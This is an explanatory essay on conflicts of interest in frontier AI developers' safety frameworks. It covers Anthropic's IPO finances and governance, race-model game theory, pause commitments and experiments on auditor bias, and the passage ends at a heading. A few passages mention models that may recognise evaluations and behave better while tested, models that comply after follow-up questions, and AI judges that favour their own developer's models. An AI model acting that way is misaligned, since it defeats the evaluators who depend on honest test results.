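# Conflicts of interest in AI developers' own safety plans

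## What the plans promise and where the conflict lies

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Each publishes plans for keeping its own models safe and earns money by making those models more capable. The companies also do most of the checking on whether they have followed their plans.

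### Two kinds of safety plan

A safety plan is any document in which a developer explains how it will keep its AI safe. Some plans are strategy statements, which give the developer's reasoning and general approach but no operating rules. Others are safety frameworks, whose operating rules specify which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it must do when a model has them.

In its strategy statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI explains that it once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do) to arrive in a single jump, which is why it at first held back GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a long series of steadily more useful systems, and believes the way to make the next one safe is to release the current one and learn from it, a practice it calls iterative deployment.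 OpenAI also commits to principles such as "defense in depth", which means layering several safeguards so that all of them would have to fail before harm occurs.

OpenAI's statement does not specify a test result that would stop a release. OpenAI foresees risks that become "unacceptable even relative to benefits", and says it could respond by testing in secure settings, restricting a model to trusted users, or releasing tools that the AI has developed while keeping the AI itself back. It refers to its safety framework for the criteria. The statement's central claim, that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", may well be right, since many faults only appear in use. But OpenAI also has a financial interest in that claim because it sells access to its models.

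OpenAI's safety plan is called the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. They use different terms but have much the same general structure.

### One model's way through a framework

Suppose a developer has nearly finished training a new model, M, and the developer's safety framework lists biological weapons as a danger to test for. Testers ask M questions that a malicious person with a little laboratory training might ask, and compare M's help with what that person could find elsewhere. They also try to draw out abilities that M does not readily show, because a cursory test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

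The company then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers specified safeguards. The threshold might be "substantial help to a novice who wants to make a known pathogen". If M is below the threshold, the company can release it with ordinary precautions. Otherwise, the company must also filter out dangerous requests, monitor users, and protect M's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, from theft.

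Engineers build the safeguards, testers attack them, and senior managers decide from the evidence whether the protection is good enough. The managers may release the model to everyone, release it to a few vetted customers or hold it back. A pause commitment requires the company to stop training the model, or not to release it, if the required safeguards are not ready. A competitor clause allows the company to relax its requirements because of what rivals do.

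Most of this requires judgment. Someone has to decide what "substantial" means, and the choice of test can determine the result. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes research in which Anthropic warned that a model may refuse an improper request at first, then supply the information after several follow-up questions. A model could therefore pass a test that uses single questions but fail one that uses whole conversations. Anthropic also pointed out that a model that refuses every question about self-harm will score well on refusals without being any safer for a person in distress.

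Frameworks of this kind became an industry norm through the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed around a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to publish a framework, to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. The pledge was voluntary and left the companies to set the thresholds, though some governments have since made frameworks a legal duty. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework helped inspire the commitments.

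### One company, four roles

In medicine, law and public office, someone has a conflict of interest when a secondary interest could sway how they carry out their primary duty. A doctor who runs a drug's trial and owns shares in its manufacturer has one, even if her trial is honest in every detail. The term describes her circumstances and does not imply that she cheated or that owning shares is improper. But other people cannot tell whether the shares affected her judgment, so they discount her results or ask someone without shares to check them.

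The developers have stated their primary duty themselves. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and Anthropic's certificates of incorporation similarly bind the company to develop AI responsibly "for the long term benefit of humanity" (Willison, 2026). The secondary interests are money, reputation and competitive position.

A developer's conflict is wider than the doctor's because one company fills four roles. It writes the standard, as the developer of M did in choosing the word "substantial". It tests the model, and Kumari reports that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies. Its own managers decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. It may also amend the standard, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

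There are legitimate reasons for each of these. The developer knows M best and has access to it months before anyone else, and testing during training lets engineers repair a fault before release. Rules for a technology this new also go out of date. OpenAI says that revision is a built-in principle of its framework, "to avoid ossifying" as particular safety methods become obsolete. But a developer that can replace an obsolete threshold can also move one that M is about to cross, and an outsider who sees only the new text may be unable to tell which has happened.

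The problem remains when testing is automated. Companies increasingly use AI models as judges to grade other models' answers. According to Kumari, Anthropic has cautioned that such judges can overlook harmful content and favour models from the same developer.

### What a developer stands to gain

Anthropic's finances are the best documented of the three because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up 47% from the second quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Several of the big contracts require Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the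 capacity, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out. A long pause would therefore reduce its income while leaving it with much of the cost. Anthropic could probably afford a short pause, since it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale brought in more.

Anthropic's investors have interests of their own. The Tech Portal values Amazon's and Google's stakes at more than $100 billion each at the offer price of $83 a share. Both companies also sell computing to Anthropic, under commitments that the Los Angeles Times puts at $110 billion and $114.5 billion. Google also competes with Anthropic as an AI developer.

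Employees hold shares too. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that employees other than founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, when the price rose by more than 34%. A tester with shares gains from a smooth launch but would also lose from a disaster. The developers' best reply to the worry about conflicts of interest is that unsafe products ruin companies, so owners want safety. That argument is sound for faults that customers notice and punish, but much weaker for harm to people who never bought the product, or harm that arrives years after the shares have been sold.

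Rivalry is another source of conflict. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) cites analysts and experts who doubt that any leading laboratory would slow down while a competitor could take the advantage. Rivalry also influences people who don't care about money. If a manager believes that her competitors are careless, her desire to stay ahead of them will feel to her like a concern for safety.

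### What Anthropic tells its investors

A company must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, before it can sell shares to the American public. Anthropic (2026) announced a confidential draft on 1 June. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October.

The draft that Wang and Soni reviewed shows the conflict plainly. In it, Anthropic described safety work as "resource-intensive", called its returns unclear, and told investors that it must divide limited funds among computing power, staff and safety. It also said that new models drive usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. The draft gave no figure for safety spending, but Anthropic had stated separately that about 6% of its research computing went to safety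 work in a sample week in July.

In other passages, Anthropic warns that a model's dangerous abilities may be discovered only after release, and that it might then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", a phrase quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. New models might also arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard in time, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that "capability could outpace safety".

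Opinions differ on how candid this is. The Los Angeles Times finds the effort to warn investors remarkable. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, has nearly the opposite impression. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to look like a normal company. As he reads it, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its premises but will slow down only if the whole industry does, and it expects to lose to rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. The warnings alone prove little about sincerity, since companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. On money and voting rights, the prospectus is better evidence than a blog post because a false statement in it exposes the company to legal liability.

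OpenAI has no public prospectus. It filed a confidential draft on 8 June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was delaying the listing amid safety concerns (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). Later reports suggest a financial motive too. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, some $20 billion below forecast, according to La Región's *La creadora de ChatGPT prevé salir a Bolsa en 2027* (2026). By December it had lowered its fundraising targets because investors were less interested than it expected, and the listing had moved to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Altman's stated reason may be the true one, but outsiders have no good way to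 tell it from the financial one.

### Structures meant to restrain profit

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects alongside shareholders' financial interests. This gives directors legal cover to put safety before profit but does not require them to do so in any given case. Under Delaware law, only shareholders above a minimum stake can sue over how directors balance these interests.

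The voting rights are the more binding restraints. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body independent of the investors, holds a single share that elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold another share, with 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters. According to The Tech Portal, public shareholders cannot outvote either the trust or the founders. The founders' control lasts until about three years after the number still at the company falls below three.

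So a fund manager who wants M released before the end of the quarter can complain or sell but cannot replace the board, which is a real protection. But the founders and staff who remain in charge own shares themselves. thezvi reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. On his reading, employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, which favours staff who have given up some of their gain. He also considers the Trust a sound governance body but doubts that it is an AI safety body. The Los Angeles Times, by contrast, describes its overseers as experts in AI safety and public policy, though it finds it unclear what would happen if the trustees lost faith in the founders, and the directors elected by the trustees tried to change course.

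Under OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the operating company, a public benefit corporation. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practice and can require further safeguards or halt a release. On paper this gives the foundation more direct power over M than the Trust has, since the Trust acts only through the directors it elects. But nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the operating company's board when the arrangement began, so they were largely overseeing themselves. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company, and has no listed shares of its own.

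### Sincere, adequate, followed

Arguments about safety plans often mix three questions that can have different answers. One is whether the people who wrote the plan meant it. The Next Web offers two explanations for why companies warn about AI while releasing stronger models. They may believe the warnings and want rules that bind their competitors too, or they may be protecting their reputations in case something goes wrong, since they lose nothing by publishing a warning.

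A sincere plan can still be inadequate. If a dangerous model can tell when it is being tested and behaves better during tests, honest testers who follow every rule will pass it. Anthropic's draft prospectus, as quoted by Wang and Soni, describes models' possible awareness of evaluation as "a significant limitation" on the company's ability to assess their safety. Conversely, a company that cares only about its image might adopt good rules and keep them, because breaking them in public would be embarrassing.

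A company that writes a good plan in good faith may still not follow it when doing so is expensive. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." In the message, quoted by Hindustan Times, he argued that the money raised made this easier. Three weeks earlier, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) had advised investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would still hold after a missed revenue target. When Amodei made his promise, Anthropic had not yet had a revenue target to meet as a listed company.

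## Theory: when would a company keep a costly safety promise?

Whether Anthropic would hold a model back after missing a revenue target depends partly on its managers' character, which no theory can determine. Economists and game theorists ask what a company would do if it responded only to its incentives. Their models leave out a good deal, but they help identify when a costly promise is worth keeping.

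### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of the problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

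A safe win is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, dropping precautions helps a team's chances of winning more than skill does.

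Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety a little raises a team's chance of winning, but it also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = µ/(e × n), where n is the number of teams, or at full safety (s = 1) if the formula gives more than 1. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take full precautions, while five teams settle at s = 0.4, which means a 60% risk of disaster.

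Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster at µ = 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
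| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Danger usually rises with the number of rival teams. It also usually rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak will take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will drop precautions to stay in front. But when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, extra teams make it less likely that a weak and reckless one wins. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

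When capabilities are public, the leader's level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to the maximum of 1, so a smaller lead generally means fewer precautions. Anthropic has adopted a competitor clause of much the same form. Under the wording quoted in *Silent Revision* (2026), Anthropic will delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The clause would therefore stop requiring a delay in a close race, which is also when precautions are weakest in the model.

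The model has one winner and one round, with no customers or courts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) simulates something closer to the present industry. Three companies decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI models more capable, and the models increasingly speed up that research. When the companies race, they pass through the dangerous period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. If only one company adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partly.

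These percentages deserve little weight, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the commercial incentive to whatever strength would make companies race that hard. The mechanism is more persuasive. Each company gets the whole advantage of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed creates.

There is also a little experimental evidence. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces a game by Domingos and Han in which two players choose in each round between a safe step of 1 and an unsafe step of 1.5. Unsafe steps raise a player's chance of losing everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a race of this kind, though the finding in its title came from exploratory analysis, not from a prediction fixed in advance. The risk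 in that experiment fell only on the player who took it, whereas a real developer passes much of its risk on to other people and so has less reason to hold back.

### Promises that were worth making but not keeping

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when made but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. To discourage reckless lending, a government may promise never to rescue a failing bank. But once a large bank is failing, a rescue may be cheaper than a collapse. Bankers can foresee this, so they doubt the promise.

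A pause commitment has the same weakness. Its benefits come early, since it helps a company recruit cautious researchers and gives lawmakers less reason to step in. The company has to delay a launch only later, if a finished model fails a test, and by then it has already had most of the benefit. Its managers may have been sincere when they made the promise and still find at that point that they have every incentive to drop it.

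Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic later added the clause about a significant lead and announced that it was giving up the unilateral pause. It may have had good reasons, but time inconsistency makes such a change likely even without them, so the change alone is weak evidence about motive.

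Breaking a promise also has a price, and a company that cares only about money will keep its word if

p × F + R > C

where F is the fine for breaking the promise, p is the probability of having to pay it, R is the value of the reputation lost, and C is the cost of the delay.

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, or about $1.25 billion a week. Suppose a safety problem delays a new model by four weeks, and the company loses only 1% of its revenue over that period because most customers keep paying for the older models. C is then about $50 million. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. Even if the fine were certain, breaking the promise would have to cost the company another $49 million through damage to its reputation before keeping it made financial sense.

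That is a small sum for Anthropic, less than 0.1% of a year's revenue. Investors valued the company at around $2 trillion on its first day of trading, so a 1% fall in the share price would cost shareholders about $20 billion, or 400 times the cost of the delay. On these numbers, a company that expects to be caught breaking its promise keeps it, and the fine has little effect on that decision.

But exposure is far from certain. If outsiders had a one-in-ten chance of noticing, the damage to reputation would have to be about $500 million to have the same effect. A company can also limit the damage by amending the promise, or deciding that its existing safeguards are good enough, rather than openly breaking its word. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that most of the 12 developers it assessed lack a clear, binding commitment to halt development, and the best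 four score only 50% on this point. Where the wording is loose, managers can launch the model without visibly breaking the promise, and R shrinks towards zero.

The assumed cost of delay may also be much too low. If a four-week delay set back all of Anthropic's growth, and growth continued at the third quarter's rate of 47%, revenue would be about 11% lower than without the delay. At August's revenue rate, that is more than $7 billion over a year, and losing a lead over competitors could cost even more.

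Other factors missing from the formula favour keeping the promise. The delay might prevent an accident that would cost the company far more than $50 million, and safety staff might resign if managers went ahead. The managers might also not want to hurt anyone. The formula also treats the company as a single decision-maker, but the person who approves a launch may gain or lose different things from the shareholders.

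### The developers' case for building

OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that AI could do grave harm, and both build it. They have a serious defence of doing so.

Nobody can study how a capable model deceives its testers until such a model exists. OpenAI argues that safety cannot come from theory alone. It says that critiques written by AI helped people notice flaws in other AI output, and that it used the reasoning ability of its o1 model to improve that model's alignment (how well it does what people intend). It believes that greater intelligence can help align systems more intelligent than people, but concedes that this is unproven. Anthropic's early conduct fits the same reasoning. It says it trained the first Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research at first, and began releasing models once the gap with publicly available ones had narrowed.

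The developers also argue that stopping alone would achieve little. If the most careful company left the field, its customers and many of its researchers would go to less careful ones. It would also lose its standing with lawmakers, who listen to the people building the technology. If it stays, it can raise the norm for everyone. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which a company that prospers while following strict rules makes it awkward for rivals to have none. The spread of safety frameworks since 2023 is some evidence that this works.

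Being careful may also be in a company's own interest. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, set out the standard economic reasons in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Customers pay more for products they know to be safe, and accidents bring lawsuits, lost reputation and tighter regulation. They add that companies consist of people who care about their effect on the world, and that this concern rarely gives them a reason to be less careful.

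Given these points, a company can consistently warn about AI and build it. It might wish that nobody were building such systems and still believe, correctly, that the world is safer if it builds them too.

### How the defence stands up

The argument from research is valid but limited, because studying frontier models is different from advancing the frontier, and neither requires selling the result to millions of people. OpenAI responds that use reveals faults that laboratories miss. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi agrees that releasing models and learning from them makes sense for now, but only if developers use the lessons partly "to figure out when to stop". In its framework, OpenAI does promise to "halt further development" when a model reaches a critical threshold.

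His deeper objection is to OpenAI's assumption that progress will be gradual. If safeguards that held for one model can fail abruptly on the next, a good record with the first is weak evidence about the second. He also doubts that AI will remain a tool under human direction, because companies that give it more autonomy will outcompete those that keep a person in charge of every step. And he points out that releasing ChatGPT mainly drew a rush of money and attention into the field and turned OpenAI into a product company. Those effects would count against the release even if OpenAI learned a lot about safety from it.

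Critics of Anthropic make a related point about its history. Before founding the company, Amodei and several colleagues led much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, partly because they thought someone else would soon build such models anyway. The journalist Karen Hao concluded from her reporting that no other company was prepared to spend on that scale until ChatGPT had succeeded. If she is right, people who feared a race did much to start it. Her conclusion can't be tested, and rivals would probably have built such models eventually. The episode also doesn't settle what Anthropic should do now that it has many competitors. But it is a reason for caution when people who are about to speed up a technology describe it as inevitable.

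Askell and colleagues acknowledge limits to the argument from reputation and liability. Customers can't easily judge how safe an AI model is. The worst accidents would also cost more than any company could pay, so a company has little financial reason to consider losses beyond those that would bankrupt it. Drug companies also gain from being first, but they don't race to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because regulation and liability make them pay for failures. This part of the developers' defence therefore depends on laws that make AI developers pay for their failures too.

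Some critics go further and argue that competition for capital makes restraint impossible. They argue that frontier models are so expensive that only investors and computing suppliers who expect very large returns will fund them, and that these backers would not pay for a model that managers might withhold. A company that intended to honor its pause commitment would therefore lose its funding to one that did not, and the commitments that survive would be those that have not yet required a sacrifice.

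The pressure is real but overstated in this version of the argument. Investors put billions into Anthropic while its pause commitment was in force, although they may never have expected it to constrain the company. Anthropic's public shareholders also cannot outvote its founders. Critics once cited Meta as proof that a developer could skip a safety framework without penalty, but Meta has since published one.

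### When "a rival would do it anyway" holds

The developers rely most on the claim that if they stopped, a less careful rival would take their place. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can all make this claim about one another at once. Each may be right about its rivals, yet all of them might stop if they expected the others to. Meta has written the claim about rivals into its operating rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that Meta promises to stop only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so an equally dangerous model from a competitor could release Meta from its promise.

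Askell and colleagues show what it takes to escape this trap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gets 10 if it and its rival are both careful and 4 if both are careless. If only one is careful, the careful company gets 1 and the careless one gets 8. Being careful is then the better choice if the chance that the rival will be careful is above 60%. If being careful alone left the company with 3 instead of 1, a chance of just over one in three would be enough. But if a careless company facing a careful rival got 12, being careful would never be the better choice, however much the companies trusted each other. Assurances between companies can help in the first two cases, but the last requires changing the payoffs, for instance with penalties.

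*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) extends the analysis to two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. The firms care only about profit, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Danger begins when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the state of safety knowledge, which improves at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of top development speed. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the effective danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown. If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is unstable, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. Between these limits, either racing or a permanent slowdown can persist, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

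In one illustration, the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the danger is 0.9. Both firms would do better if they slowed down together. A leader that slows alone against a rival that always races is only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced, but that is enough to make racing the rational choice. So "a rival would do it anyway" can accurately describe what both firms expect, even if they could change it.

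*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more pessimistically, that racing is the only rational strategy even when everyone shares the risk of ruin. The main difference is that the winner takes nearly the whole prize in this model, while the second firm keeps earning in Fudenberg and Koh's. Today's market looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, since several developers have large revenues at the same time. But a manager who expects AI to start improving itself may believe that the first company to reach that point will keep everything. A manager who believes this will race, as the more pessimistic model predicts.

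The size of a company's lead also matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an AI Futures Project estimate that if development in the leading country halted, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. The gap between two American companies is probably shorter. Gan adds that extra time helps only if safety research turns it into protection, and nobody has measured how fast it does so. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models countries instead of companies, suggests that pausing stays rational until further safety work is worth less than getting ahead of the rival. A short pause could therefore be in a leader's own interest even if a long one would lose it the lead.

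Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh find that when danger is in the middle range and companies keep new models hidden for a time, a mutual slowdown lasts only if rivals see those models soon enough. Armstrong and colleagues find that information about rivals raises the risk. The results differ because teams in Armstrong's model choose once and can't respond to what others do. Real developers release model after model, so they can react if a rival breaks a truce. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could therefore help companies trust one another, as well as test the models. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the industry must slow down, and he and Altman each committed their companies to giving evaluators such access.

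The rival argument is strongest when some competitor is close enough to take the lead and would go ahead whatever anyone else did. Even then, it justifies joining the race only if the new entrant makes the outcome safer. In the race model with µ = 2, e = 1 and no information, adding a third team raises the risk of disaster from zero to 33%. A careful company that joined would have to improve its rivals' behaviour enough to make up for the competition it adds.

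The argument also gives a developer no reason to oppose an enforced limit that covers all its rivals. In Gan's model of the three companies, a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds everyone. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, covers safety controls and audits but not speed. Gan expects no slowdown from it, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

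## Experiments on people with a stake in the answer

Economic models of an AI race mostly assume that a company can easily find out how dangerous its AI is before deciding what to do. In practice, employees have to judge the danger, and their shares, their colleagues and the launch date all put pressure on them to judge it low. Economists and psychologists have tested how well people judge under such pressure. None of the main experiments involved an AI company, but the participants did similar work, either measuring something against a limit or estimating the value of something their own side wanted to look good.

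### Auditors paid by the polluter

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires highly polluting plants to file an environmental audit every year. Normally the plant chooses a private audit firm and pays it. The auditors visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator. A firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports. But a plant that dislikes its results can hire another firm, so auditors gain from a reputation for leniency. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

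*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, on 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a new system and assigned each of them an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover honest work. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

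Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The results for particulates (dust and soot) were stark. Auditors put 93% of these plants within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% of them above it. The auditors' readings also bunched just below the limit:

| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Colleges |
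|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Bunching alone doesn't prove that anyone lied, because plants might clean up just enough to pass, or the regulator might have set the limit where most plants already were. But the colleges' readings didn't bunch, as they would have in either case.

Across all pollutants, the share of readings that auditors under the usual system reported as within the limit was 29 percentage points higher than the share the colleges found. The new system cut that gap to about 5 points. For readings just below the limit, the gap fell from 27 points to about 8. Some firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), and the same firm was 18 points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come just from attracting more honest people.

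About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. But the share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the measured effect. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

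The regulator's approach to enforcement probably explains this pattern. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants cleaned up where an honest report would have consequences for them. More honest testing of AI models might likewise change little unless a bad result had consequences for the developer.

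The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised. Two years may also be too short for auditors and the colleges checking them to start colluding.

Capability thresholds give AI testers a similar line to stay below. If a developer's models repeatedly scored just under one, outsiders could not tell from the scores alone whether the models were safe, the threshold was set conveniently high, or the testing was lenient. Someone else would have to repeat the tests. Whether outside evaluators would do better than the developer depends partly on who chooses and pays them.

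### Sincere and still biased

Laboratory experiments have found that people with a stake in the answer can misjudge it without realizing, even when they have good reason to be accurate. This problem is subtler than that of an auditor who knowingly records a reading he never took.

Self-serving bias appears even in simple questions of fairness. In an early experiment, people imagined that one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten, and said what the second should earn. Those who imagined being the ten-hour worker said $35.24 on average, while those who imagined being the seven-hour worker said $30.29. Equal hourly pay would give the second worker $35.71, and equal total pay would give $25. Both principles are defensible, and each group tended towards the one that favoured it.

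Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review experiments that they and their colleagues ran on the same bias in negotiations. In the experiments on legal disputes, the researchers randomly made people plaintiffs or defendants and gave them extensive material about the case. The two sides formed different views of what was fair, and this bias made negotiations more likely to fail. Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the bias to people on opposite sides weighing the same evidence differently. Fewer negotiations failed when the researchers counteracted it. They also found the bias in pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, though a field study is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment.

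OpenAI's belief that releasing models aids safety also suits its business. The experiments suggest that OpenAI's staff would probably find the belief more convincing than equally well-informed people with no financial stake would, but they don't suggest that it is wrong.

Professional training doesn't seem to remove the bias. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms. Half were asked to imagine that the company in each case had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%. The difference is modest and only just statistically significant, but the groups' instructions differed only in a sentence about an imaginary client. The auditors also had reason to be on guard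 against bias, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and their consent form mentioned bias in its title.

A second experiment tested whether people could put their loyalties aside when it paid to do so. The researchers divided 112 people into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each. All four read the same file on a company for sale. After advising their clients, the advisers gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned a bonus if it came close to an independent panel's valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

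The advisers knew that their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the panel's figure. In a third experiment, with another 112 people, 57% of advisers bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the panel's, but only 25% were.

Contrary to the team's predictions, advisers who stood to gain from their client's success were not significantly more biased than those on a flat fee, and getting to know the client made no significant difference either. Each combination of role and pay had only about nine advisers, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. But even the advisers on a flat fee were biased, though they gained nothing by favouring their client. Taking away a safety tester's shares might therefore leave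 much of her bias in place if she still thinks of the launch as her team's project.

These results fit the theory of moral seduction that Moore, Tetlock and colleagues present in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006). In this theory, conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their noticing. If the theory is right, a manager's evident sincerity is poor evidence that her judgment is sound, and accusing her of lying would miss the problem.

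Moore's advisers kept their clients and stayed biased despite a small bonus for accuracy. The Gujarat reform cut the tie between auditor and client and added checks, and the same audit firms reported much more truthfully. This may be partly because it is easier to stop inventing readings than to stop believing one's own side. For a developer, the comparison favours moving a judgment to people outside the launch team over asking the team to try harder to be objective.

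Carnegie Mellon University describes research in which physicians and financial planners assessed conflict-of-interest policies. Both groups showed bias when the rules were for their own profession, and the effect was stronger among the planners. George Loewenstein, one of the researchers, had heard hospital staff object to such a policy and wondered whether their objections would seem ridiculous if they concerned another field. He still wanted professionals to help draft the rules, since they know the work. AI developers can claim a role in drafting for the same reason, but that doesn't entitle them to write the rules alone.

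### When advisers admit their conflict

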